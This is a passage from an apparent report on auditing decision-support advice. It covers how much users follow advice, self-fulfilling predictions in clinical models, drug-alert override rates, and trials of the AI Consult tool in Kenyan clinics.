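B, C and P are the lists of percentages in the bold recommendation, the cautious recommendation and the participant's portfolio. A portfolio scores 0 if it matches the cautious recommendation and 1 if it matches the bold one. After adjustment for where participants started, the two groups' scores differed by 0.368 (95% confidence interval 0.303 to 0.433), so about 37% of the difference in advice appeared in their portfolios.

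Of the 400 participants, 323 (81%) revised their portfolios. Among those, 95% moved towards the recommendation, on average by about half of the suggested change. Including people who changed nothing, the average was 41% of the suggested change. This measure is less strict than pass-through, because some people might have revised their first answer in that direction anyway. Comparing two randomly assigned recommendations cancels out any revisions that both groups would have made.

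| | Difference between the recommendations | Difference between final portfolios |
|---|---|---|
| Expected annual return | 3.1 points | 1.2 points |
| Volatility (standard deviation of returns) | 6.3 points | 2.1 points |
| Share in very-high-risk products | 20 points | 8.1 points |

A ledger that credited the bold advice with the full 3.1 points would overstate its effect on users by about two and a half times. The users also took on more risk to get the extra return. The study found no detectable difference in the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above that of a safe investment, divided by volatility.

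This doesn't show that the advice was useless. The two recommendations had similar Sharpe ratios. Which one was better depends on how the products' returns move together, and participants weren't given that information. No group went without advice, so the experiment can't show whether either recommendation was better than none.

A short explanation made no clear difference. Pass-through was 41% with one and 32% without, but the gap could easily be due to chance. Overconfidence may matter more. Of the participants, 27% believed that their original portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk than the recommendation, and only 3% were right. People who wrongly believed this moved 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for the others. Participants reported these beliefs after deciding, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

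The 37% comes from a single decision about imaginary savings and two particular portfolios, so using it as a standard discount for financial advice would be a mistake. An organisation can get a better figure from its adviser's own ledger if it has two defensible recommendations and is willing to assign them at random.

### The same advice from a banker

Compliance also depends on who seems to be giving the advice. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, ran an experiment in 2021 with customers at two branches of a large German savings bank. The customers had €100 to invest in each of ten real personal loans. They made their choices, received advice and chose again. Some of them, selected by lottery, were paid according to the results.

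The main comparison covers 87 customers. Some learned that the advice came from an AI system, and the others learned that it came from a banker working with one. Their final decisions were 15.5 percentage points more likely to match the advice when a banker was involved. The increase was 21.3 points for riskier loans, but it was smaller and not statistically significant for safer ones.

Customers followed the banker and AI together more often than the AI alone, though the advice was no better. Each source was right about seven of the ten loans. On the four loans where their recommendations and risk ratings were identical, customers followed the banker and AI together 79% of the time, against 68% for the AI alone. A third group, who thought the advice came only from a banker, followed it about as often as those who knew a banker had worked with an AI. In a later online experiment, Yang and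 colleagues found evidence that the difference came mainly from greater emotional trust in a human adviser.

After receiving advice, customers in the banker-and-AI group earned about 45% more than those in the AI-only group, although the margin of error is roughly 10% to 90%. They gained because they trusted advice that was mostly right. The researchers warn that the same trust would have cost customers money if the AI had been unreliable.

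A ledger should record who delivered the advice as well as what it was. If a bank starts having its staff deliver the advice of an unchanged model, the offer effect may rise sharply, and someone reading only the average results could conclude that the model had improved.

### Plans that users abandon midway

A plan with several steps is harder to credit, because the value of one step can depend on whether the user takes the next. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, give an example that one can read as a choice of treatment. The software recommends a new drug and then a particular follow-up. Doctors who don't normally use the drug would, left to themselves, choose the wrong follow-up. With one set of the paper's numbers, the results are:

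| What the doctor does | Value |
|---|---|
| Usual treatment | 0.50 |
| New drug and recommended follow-up | 0.55 |
| New drug and the doctor's own follow-up | −0.45 |

The whole plan gains 0.05 over usual treatment, but taking only the first step loses 0.95. The recommended follow-up alone has no value, since patients who never start the drug don't need it. The scores for the separate steps therefore don't add up to the plan's score.

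If doctors follow each step with probability q, the average value is 0.50 + q(q − 0.95). At 90% compliance, the average is 0.455, which is worse than the 0.50 expected without the software's advice. The advice helps only if doctors follow each step more than 95% of the time. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, in other examples, even rare departures from an ideal plan can make the loss arbitrarily large.

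Partial compliance can also work better than either usual treatment or the full plan if the doctor's own follow-up is better than the plan's. In the paper's second version of the example, following each step half the time gives 0.775, compared with 0.50 for usual treatment and 0.55 for the full plan.

Keepers of a ledger should score a plan as a whole and record the step at which the user stopped. If they randomise, they should do so once, at the start, to measure the effect of offering the whole plan. Comparing patients who finished a treatment with those who stopped would be misleading, as it is among patients taking a placebo, because people often stop when they are getting worse.

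### When the best decision is not the best advice

If users will follow only part of the advice, an adviser might do better by recommending something other than the ideal decision. In the drug example, software that expects 90% compliance should recommend the usual treatment. Doctors reason this way when they prescribe one pill a day instead of three because they expect patients to forget some.

McLaughlin and Spiess tested the idea with 1,083 people in an online hiring game. Each participant decided whether to hire each of 25 invented applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. All the engineers were good, so participants needed no help with them.

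One algorithm gave the recommendation most likely to be right for each personality type. Another gave the best advice for applicants who weren't engineers. The second algorithm recommended rejecting all applicants of type E, although at least half of them were good, and relied on participants to hire the engineers anyway.

| Advice | Correct decisions | Recommendations overridden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
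| Most accurate for all applicants | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Most useful for non-engineers | 81.6% | 25.6% |

The most accurate algorithm would have scored 76% alone, so people who used it did no better than the software. People did best with the algorithm whose advice they overrode more often. A ledger that ranked these systems by compliance or accuracy would put the wrong one first. The result comes from a game in which the researchers knew exactly what information each side had, but an employer would have to guess which applicants its managers could judge for themselves.

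A serious objection to this approach is that the advice is no longer candid. Users take a recommendation to be what the system estimates is best, but it may be whatever will lead them to that choice. With a pass-through of 37%, an adviser who wants a client to move 10% of their savings would have to recommend moving 27%. A client who followed the advice exactly would move far too much, and clients who discovered the exaggeration would discount the advice even more.

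Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, go further by proposing advisers that learn when an individual expert tends to accept advice, stay silent when speaking would probably do more harm than good, and offer advice that is convincing as well as accurate. In tests that combined real data with simulated behaviour, these advisers added more value than conventional ones. Staying silent seems fairly easy to defend, especially since reading advice takes an expert's time. It is much harder to defend choosing advice partly because it will convince a particular person, since an adviser with bad aims could use the same method just as effectively.

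The hiring game suggests that adapting advice to users doesn't require deceiving them. Participants could read an explanation of how their algorithm made its recommendations, and the main results were stronger among those who answered every question about it correctly. An AI system could likewise tell a doctor that one plan is safest for patients who may stop early and that another is better for those who will finish. Exaggerated advice stops working once users know it is exaggerated, which is a good reason to avoid it.

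When a system adjusts its advice for how closely it expects users to follow it, the ledger should record both the advice shown and the decision the system estimated to be best. Reviewers can then score the two separately and check what happened to users who followed the advice exactly.

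## Advice that changes the outcome it predicts

Performativity occurs when a prediction or recommendation influences the outcome it concerns. The word comes from the philosophy of language, where "I promise" is a performative utterance because saying it makes the promise. In a shadow ledger, performativity undermines the simplest test of a forecast, waiting to see whether it comes true, because people may act on the forecast in the meantime and so affect the outcome.

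Advice can change the outcome it predicts in three ways. The most common is that someone acts on it. For example, a hospital's model predicts that a patient will be back within 30 days, so a nurse arranges a follow-up visit and the patient stays well at home. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast this with a model whose prediction of death may lead doctors to stop life-saving treatment and so cause the death.

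A prediction can also change how the public behaves. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that predicts the fastest route after a concert. So many drivers take that route that it jams. Borrowers may change their payment habits to suit a credit model, and a share tip that reaches enough investors can move the price.

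The slowest effect comes through training. When an organisation updates a model, it usually trains the new version on recent outcomes, which the old version influenced.

### A useful warning that looks wrong

Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk of septic shock for each of 1,000 patients. Doctors treat them all early, and only 100 (10%) go into shock. The model then appears to have overestimated the risk threefold. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe this pattern for a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. They warn that the models that prompt the most successful treatment may end up with the worst apparent accuracy. A hospital could then switch off a model because its predictions had led to effective treatment.

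The log alone can't show that it worked, though, because the same 100 cases would appear if the true risk had been 10% all along and the treatment had done nothing. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how consistently clinicians act on the warnings, and treating poor apparent accuracy with high adherence as a possible sign of success. Adherence is worth logging, but it is weak evidence here because clinicians may follow false alarms just as consistently.

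A withheld-advice group distinguishes the two explanations. If 30 of every 100 patients whose warnings stayed hidden go into shock, the forecast was right and showing it prevented about 20 cases per hundred. If only 10 do, the forecast was wrong and the warnings had no effect.

### A harmful forecast that looks right

A forecast can also look accurate because it does harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) constructs an example from cancer care. The version here follows the paper's steps but uses invented numbers.

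1. A hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital wants to treat fewer people.
2. It decides to keep radiotherapy for the patients likely to live longest, on the reasoning that the side effects are more worthwhile for them.
3. Researchers train a model on past records to predict six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour. Of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, 60 survived. Of 100 with fast-growing tumours, 40 did. The model learns both rates correctly.
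4. The hospital stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours.
5. Those were the tumours that responded to radiotherapy, so survival in that group falls to 20%. Patients with slow-growing tumours never benefited from it, and their survival stays at 60%.
6. The hospital checks the model on new patients and finds that its AUC has improved.

| | Slow-growing: survived | Slow-growing: died | Fast-growing: survived | Fast-growing: died | AUC |
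|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing tumours treated | 60 | 40 | 20 | 80 | 0.71 |

The AUC here compares survivors with patients who died and counts ties as half. For a model with only two possible forecasts, an appendix to the 2023 version of the paper by van Amsterdam and colleagues gives a shortcut:

AUC = ½ × (share of survivors with the better forecast + share of deaths with the worse forecast)

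The AUC is ½ × (60/100 + 60/100) = 0.60 before the change and ½ × (60/80 + 80/120) = 0.71 after it. The model separates the two groups better because its use has widened the difference between them. Twenty more patients in 200 have died, but a hospital that monitored only the AUC would count the change as a success.

If the hospital had instead treated only fast-growing tumours, it would have halved the number of treatments without losing any lives. The AUC would have stayed at 0.60, so the harmful policy gets the better score.

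### What the theorem covers

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that some models will always behave this way. In their setting, the treatment, the outcome and the feature that the model uses each have only two values, and the mix of patients stays the same. Before the model is introduced, doctors treat everyone or no one. Afterwards, they use it to treat only the group with good prospects. If the treatment harms neither group, the AUC can't fall, however accurate the model was on past data.

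What a change in AUC means therefore depends on what doctors did before:

| Doctors now treat only | Before, they treated everyone | Before, they treated no one |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with good prospects | A rise means harm, a fall means benefit | A rise means benefit, a fall means harm |
| Patients at high risk | A rise means benefit, a fall means harm | A rise means harm, a fall means benefit |

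Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer these rules for checking whether a model already in use has done harm, and advise against relying on them for new models. The assumptions are restrictive, because most models use many features and doctors rarely treated everyone alike before a model was introduced. In simulations, the researchers also allowed treatments that help one group and harm the other. They still found harmful models whose AUC rose, sometimes by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects. But the simulations kept the two-valued feature and the uniform past treatment. The work proves that a model can have a good AUC after launch and still be harmful, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real models.

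Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that, in the same setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment made no difference to the outcome. They conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions. That conclusion goes a little too far, because the recorded outcome may not be all that matters. A hospital that treated only fast-growing tumours would spare 100 patients the side effects of a useless treatment, and its model would stay perfectly calibrated.

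Checking calibration would have exposed the harm in the radiotherapy example. The model forecast 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survived. The patients at risk of septic shock, by contrast, did better than predicted. Whoever keeps a ledger should therefore look at the direction of any gap between predicted and actual outcomes, as well as its size. A new drug, a different mix of patients or a poor forecast can also cause a gap, so its direction is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the advice helped or harmed.

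Some self-fulfilling forecasts change nothing that a ledger would normally record. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes forecasts that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If a forecast leads doctors to withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, it changes only how the patient dies. In the ledger, that patient looks the same as one whom treatment would have saved. Ledger keepers should log every decision to limit treatment after a forecast of death and not count the deaths that follow as correct predictions.

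### Training on outcomes the last model shaped

In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) imagine a score that links a drug to emergency admissions. Doctors take patients off the drug, and fewer of them end up in hospital. A new model trained on those records will underestimate the drug's danger. If it replaces the old one, doctors will have less reason to stop the drug.

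Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, illustrate what repeated updates can do with a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. Doctors treat more intensively when the score is higher. If, for illustration, each percentage point of the score prompts enough treatment to cut the risk by two-thirds of a point, the original score of 50% brings the risk down to 17%. The next version, trained on that result, gives a score of 17%, so doctors treat less and the risk rises to 39%. Later versions give 39%, 24% and 34%, and the scores eventually settle at 30%.

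By then the score is exactly right, because a score of 30% produces a risk of 30%. But the patient is worse off than under the original score, which looked badly wrong.

If doctors respond more strongly, the scores may never settle. If they cut the risk by one and a half points for each point of the score, down to the 10% minimum, successive versions of the score would alternate between 10% and 35%. Liley and colleagues prove that the scores end up alternating between two values when an extra point on the score lowers the risk by a point or more near the value where score and risk agree.

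Retraining can also make a harmful policy permanent. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for certain transplant patients with failing lungs. The hospital has a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, but denies it to anyone whose predicted chance is below 10%. The patients die, and the retrained model predicts a 0% chance for similar patients. If the machine has improved in the meantime, nobody will find out, because no such patients are treated with it.

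*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) discusses one response, which is to give less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This leaves less data to learn from and requires knowing which outcomes were influenced. A ledger can help identify them by recording whether staff saw the forecast and what they did next.

### Forecasts for a named action

"A 30% risk of shock" is incomplete because it leaves out what the doctors will do. The keepers can score "30% with usual care, 10% with immediate treatment" by comparing each figure with how often shock occurred among patients who got that kind of care. Statisticians call this prediction under intervention. A bank could do the same by forecasting the risk of default at each interest rate, since a higher rate makes default more likely. But as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, that would not stop applicants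 from changing their finances to suit the model.

According to Balcarcel and colleagues, such forecasts need detailed data, ideally from randomised trials. With ordinary records, unrecorded reasons for treatment can bias both the forecasts and their scores.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, work through the problem for a model that predicts readmission within 30 days. Clinicians see the prediction and either book a follow-up appointment or discharge the patient without one. One causal target is how many of all the patients the model flags would return if none of them had follow-up. A naive monitor counts only the flagged patients who actually had none. Invented figures for 1,000 patients show the difference:

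| | All patients, if none had follow-up | Only patients who had none |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who return | 100 of 200 (50%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Unflagged patients who stay out of hospital | 720 of 800 (90%) | 644 of 700 (92%) |

Clinicians booked appointments for the patients who worried them most, whether or not the model had flagged them. The patients left without follow-up were therefore at lower risk than the rest. Figures that don't correct for this make the model's alerts look worse than they are and its reassurances look better. A hospital that relied on these figures might withdraw a sound model or keep one that was missing more and more patients.

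Weighting can correct this bias if the records contain every reason for the clinicians' choices. To estimate the weights, the hospital first has to run the system long enough to learn how clinicians respond to it. The method also becomes less reliable as the advice improves. If clinicians trust the model enough to book appointments for nearly everyone it flags, few flagged patients are left to show what happens without one. Randomly assigning appointments would solve that, but some high-risk patients would not get one.

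Feng and colleagues compare three targets:

- The average accuracy of the model's alerts and reassurances stays above a set level.
- The same accuracy stays above a set level within each chosen subgroup.
- The predicted risks are not too extreme for patients of any kind.

They simulated a sudden change in patients' risks that made the model less accurate. Unadjusted monitoring was sometimes the quickest to raise an alarm and sometimes among the slowest. Of the adjusted methods, checking for extreme predictions was consistently the most powerful. It needs neither randomisation nor a preliminary study, but without randomisation it assumes that the clinicians' choices can be explained from the records. Its alarms are also harder to interpret, because the model may have deteriorated or its predictions may have been too extreme from the start. Randomising treatment sped up detection when the change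 affected the less common action and slowed it when the change affected the usual one.

All three targets concern whether the forecasts are still right. They don't show whether patients are better off because clinicians see the forecasts. Finding that out requires withholding the advice from someone.

### What withholding the advice costs

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose training each new version of a model only on a group for whom the model's advice was withheld, which they call a holdout set. Their example is a score that predicts the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk, and the score helps doctors decide who should take it. If researchers retrained the score on all patients, it could seriously underestimate the risk for women like those who took aspirin because of a high score. Women in the holdout set get the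 best care available without a score. Patients who had a score but went untreated can't replace this group, because their doctors chose not to treat them.

If the score is withheld from only a few patients, the model trained on them will be inaccurate for everyone else, but withholding it from many patients denies them useful advice. Suppose a health service sees 40,000 patients between updates, going without the score causes one extra bad outcome per hundred patients, and errors in a model trained on n patients without the score add 1/n to each remaining patient's risk of a bad outcome. Withholding the score from 2,000 patients would then cause about 39 extra bad outcomes, 20 among them and 19 among everyone else. Withholding it from either 500 or 8,000 would cause about 84.

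The loss per person falls as the population grows. Under the paper's assumptions, the total loss for N people grows no faster than N^(2/3), so a population eight times as large would lose at most about four times as much. If a method leaves even a small lasting bias in the score, everyone loses a little, and the total loss grows in proportion to N.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue from this that it is often unethical to give everyone the score, because the scores then become inaccurate for everyone. This is a good argument for patients as a whole, but it gives a woman whose score is withheld no reason of her own to accept a higher risk of pre-eclampsia. It would be more persuasive if patients knew about the scheme and could opt out.

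Withholding advice from individuals also fails when the advice affects people who don't receive it. A driver without the navigation app still gets stuck in jams caused by drivers who use it, so researchers would have to switch the app off in whole towns. For hospitals, van Amsterdam and colleagues consider randomising by caregiver the best experiment for showing that a model is safe to use. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that randomised trials are the gold standard but warn that a trial can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

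### Randomising the prediction itself

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test of whether predictions affect outcomes, which an organisation could run before it trains a model. The organisation assigns each case a "yes" or "no" prediction by coin toss, waits for the outcomes, and compares the two groups with a chi-squared test, a standard check on whether two rates differ by more than chance. It can't use a real model's predictions, because a good model gives "yes" and "no" to different kinds of people, whose outcomes would differ even if the predictions had no effect.

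In the simplest version, the number of cases needed in each group is:

N = χ² × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

Here a and b are the outcome rates after the two predictions, and χ² is 3.841, the test statistic's threshold for significance at the 5% level. If the rates are 10% and 15%, N is 3.841 × 0.4375 / 0.005, or about 336.

Gower-Winter and Krempl present this as the minimum for reliable detection, which is too optimistic. They derive the formula by putting the expected counts into the test and setting the result equal to 3.841. In real samples, the result will fall below that value about half the time, so 336 cases per group give only even odds of detecting the effect. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 685 per group, or nearly 1,400 in total.

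However many cases there are, some effects will be too small to detect. Gower-Winter and Krempl call these "regions of indistinguishability". With 100 cases per group, the test would miss even a rise from 10% to 20% about half the time. The test can also miss a large effect if the predictions help some people and harm others, because the benefits and harms cancel out in the averages. A negative result therefore doesn't prove that predictions have no influence.

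The researchers knew of no dataset built to study the question, so they used records from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion shop that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. Position detectably affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that tests on samples of 100,000 detected it only 52% of the time. This case is more informative about the statistics of tiny effects than about forecasts, because a position on a page is not a prediction.

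Giving people random predictions seems acceptable when mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, and those affected have agreed to take part, as they might for film recommendations. In a hospital, a random forecast would deceive doctors about a patient's risk and could kill someone. Warning doctors that some forecasts are random would be more honest, but they would then trust every forecast less, and the test would understate the effect. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that if an effect is too subtle to test for without unacceptable harm, it may be wrong to deploy a model in that setting unless another method can detect the effect.

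It is usually better to randomise something true. An organisation can randomise whether to show a genuine forecast, or which of two defensible recommendations to give, as the Korean pension experiment did. This also comes closer to measuring the effect of the system's real advice, which is what a ledger's keepers want to know.

### When the advice reaches everyone

The theory of performative prediction, which Kehrenberg and colleagues date to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues, offers limited help once everyone gets the advice. Its central distinction is between stable and optimal models. A stable model is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. An optimal model has the lowest error of all possible models when each is tested on the data that its own use produces. In general, a model can be either one without being the other.

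An organisation can often reach a stable model by retraining repeatedly, if people respond smoothly to changes in the model. Finding an optimal one is much harder because it requires knowing how people would respond to every alternative. If error only measures inaccurate prediction, neither kind of model is necessarily good for the people it affects. The risk score that settled at 30% was stable, and withholding radiotherapy improved a model's AUC. An adviser rewarded only for predictive accuracy would therefore have a reason to steer outcomes. Fybish and Susnjak reviewed 84 works and found that practitioners still had no simple way to judge how serious the problem is in a given case. They propose a matrix that rates a system by the strength of its influence and the severity of the consequences.

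Liley and colleagues point out that once everyone gets the score, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The keepers of a ledger can still report how people fared under the advice, and can compare this with earlier years if they also list whatever else changed.

When a cut-off automatically triggers an action, comparing the outcomes of people just above and just below it can reveal more about the action's effect. Model updates normally spoil this comparison, because the same score may mean different things in different versions. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by calculating the scores each patient would have had under other versions and comparing patients whose whole sets of scores are similar.

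In a simulated heart disease prevention programme with room for 30% of patients, the referral cut-off moved from a 10% risk to about 18%. The method estimated that referral raised attendance at a preventive visit by 24.0 percentage points, and the true figure was 24.7. An organisation using the method has to keep every old version of the model working. The estimate applies only to people near the cut-off, so it would not show how referral affects those at highest risk.

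Recorded benchmark decisions also help here. Suppose doctors write down a plan for each of 1,000 patients, then see the advice and make a final decision. The advice leaves the plan unchanged in 880 cases, and 60 of those patients have bad outcomes. It changes the plan in the other 120 cases, and 12 of those patients have bad outcomes. The 60 bad outcomes would have happened without the advice too. Anywhere from none to all of the other 120 patients could have had bad outcomes without it, so the total would have been between 60 and 180, compared with the actual 72. The advice therefore prevented at most 108 bad outcomes and caused at most 12.

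These bounds assume that the advice works only through the recorded decision and that the doctors would have carried out their first plans. After two years with the system, a doctor's first plan may already reflect what the system usually recommends, in which case the bounds leave out any effect the advice had on the doctor's habits. The organisation can still test whether the next version is better than the current one by giving it to a random half of its doctors. To test whether either version is better than no system, it would have to switch the advice off for some doctors for long enough that their old habits return.

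## What audits of medical decision support have found

Hospitals were auditing software's advice long before language models, mostly by counting how often doctors overrode drug alerts. These alerts warn doctors, as they prescribe, about an allergy, a dose or two drugs that interact badly. Override counts are easy to produce but hard to interpret. Newer audits add experts' ratings and patients' outcomes, and the ratings don't always match the outcomes.

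### Drug alerts

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies from the previous two decades. Doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. For drug interaction alerts alone, the appropriate share ranged from 0% to 95%. It was 0% in one study and 82% in another, both begun in intensive care in 2016.

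Careless reviewing is an unlikely explanation, because reviewers within a study usually agreed closely (κ values of 0.79 to 0.97). But each study had its own definition of an appropriate override, and a high κ shows only that reviewers applied that definition consistently, which doesn't establish that it was a good one.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined what US doctors did after overriding drug interaction alerts. At primary-care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, prescribers overrode 60% of 24,849 alerts between 2009 and 2011. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. They drew this sample from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so the figure may not hold for prescribers in general.

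Prescribers had to give a reason for each override. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, they said they would monitor the patient. The researchers searched the charts for the necessary test, with a deadline for each drug that ranged from three days for methotrexate to twelve weeks for lithium. Only 43 of the 121 patients (35.5%) had the test in time. Across all reasons, 214 of the 496 overrides (43%) were both appropriate and followed by the promised action. A ledger that records "will monitor" should therefore also record when the test is due and whether it was done.

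These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but newer ones have not settled the question. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated an average override rate of 79.8% for drug interaction alerts. The share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Only five of the studies examined clinical outcomes.

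### What an override rate measures

An override rate depends heavily on how the software presents its alerts. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports on a hospital with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1%. Overall, 67% of flagged prescriptions went ahead. If the hospital had switched off the reminders, that figure would have been 44%, even if every doctor had behaved the same way.

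The override rate also depends on what doctors know about the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 alerts about common painkillers for patients who break these drugs down slowly because of their genes. Emergency staff overrode 4% of the alerts, while family and internal medicine doctors overrode 52%. Much of that gap may come from patients' histories. When a patient had taken such a painkiller before, doctors overrode 60% of alerts, compared with about 4% otherwise. A family doctor renewing an old prescription has evidence that the patient tolerates the drug, although it may not stay safe.

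Prescribers are sometimes right to override alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022) reports that prescribers at a teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. One pair of blood thinners caused half of all the alerts.

A high override rate can come from careful doctors or careless ones. Suppose 80 of 1,000 alerts deserve action, and two doctors each override 920 alerts, a rate of 92%. One acts on exactly the 80 that deserve it. The other overrides alerts without reading them, and so ignores about 74 of those 80.

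Reviewing a sample of overrides would barely distinguish the two doctors, because all of the first doctor's overrides are appropriate and so are 846 of the second's 920, or 92%. They differ far more in the share of *warranted* alerts they overrode, which is 0% for the first and 92% for the second. To calculate that share, reviewers must also examine accepted alerts. The Seoul reviewers approved of 92.4% of responses and 7.3% of alerts, which is consistent with doctors having mishandled most of the warranted alerts or none of them.

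Decision support software can be useful even when doctors override most of its alerts. If an alert takes five seconds to dismiss and one in fifty prevents a serious bleed, the alerts may well be worth having. But doctors can also stop reading alerts when false alarms are frequent, so the software's value depends on what happens to patients with and without it.

The evidence on the effects of drug interaction alerts is thin. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found only eight studies with a comparison group, covering 43,413 patients. The alerts changed what doctors prescribed (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 4.27), but did not clearly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). Deaths were rare and slightly more common with the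 alerts, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### AI Consult and the errors in the notes

The best-studied recent system is AI Consult, a tool based on the language model GPT-4o. Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in Nairobi, built it for its clinical officers, the non-physicians who diagnose and treat most patients in Kenyan primary care. The tool reads an officer's notes during the visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

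*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits in 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed the written notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool, or about one treatment error avoided in every 14 visits. Those figures imply that roughly 55% of visits without the tool had a treatment error, compared with 48% of visits with it.

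In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose officer had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. The difference was not statistically significant.

The fall in errors is encouraging, but some of it may reflect better notes instead of better care, because the tool prompts officers to complete their notes and the physicians judged the visits from those notes. In the Nigerian clinics described earlier, reviewers reading notes also saw more improvement than physicians who had met the patients. When GPT-4.1 rated the Nairobi visits, it found a 22% fall in treatment errors, larger than the physicians found. OpenAI makes both GPT-4.1 and the model behind the tool, and the larger figure is a reason not to let one model grade advice from another made by the same company. Several of the study's authors also came from OpenAI.

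The study also shows how quickly a benchmark can shift. Among officers with the tool, the share of visits whose first signal was red fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that officers were learning, which seems plausible. If so, the officers' first notes became less useful as a benchmark.

### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested the tool in a trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly gave 52 of 103 clinical officers access to it and enrolled 9,691 of the officers' patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. A panel of family physicians then decided whether treatment had failed, for instance because the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency care or died. Neither the callers nor the panel knew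 which officers had the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, however, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

This can happen because chance assigned officers, not patients, to the two groups. With only about six officers per clinic, some clinics ended up lopsided. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw an officer with the tool, but at Pipeline only 90 of 675 did. If treatment fails more often at some clinics for unrelated reasons, the raw comparison credits or blames the tool for that difference. An invented example with two clinics gives the same raw rates as the trial:

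| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Failures at clinic A | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) |
| Failures at clinic B | 70 of 2,000 (3.5%) | 98 of 3,500 (2.8%) |
| Both clinics | 100 of 5,000 (2.0%) | 110 of 5,000 (2.2%) |

The tool cuts failures by a fifth in each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with it because most of its patients went to the riskier clinic. Differences between officers can have a similar effect if a few busy officers have unusually many failures.

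The adjusted estimate deserves more weight because it accounts for these imbalances and was the trial's main analysis, but it is too imprecise to show whether the tool reduced failures. It is about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The raw difference is also inconclusive, at 1.5 more failures per 1,000 with a margin of error of at least 6 either way. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

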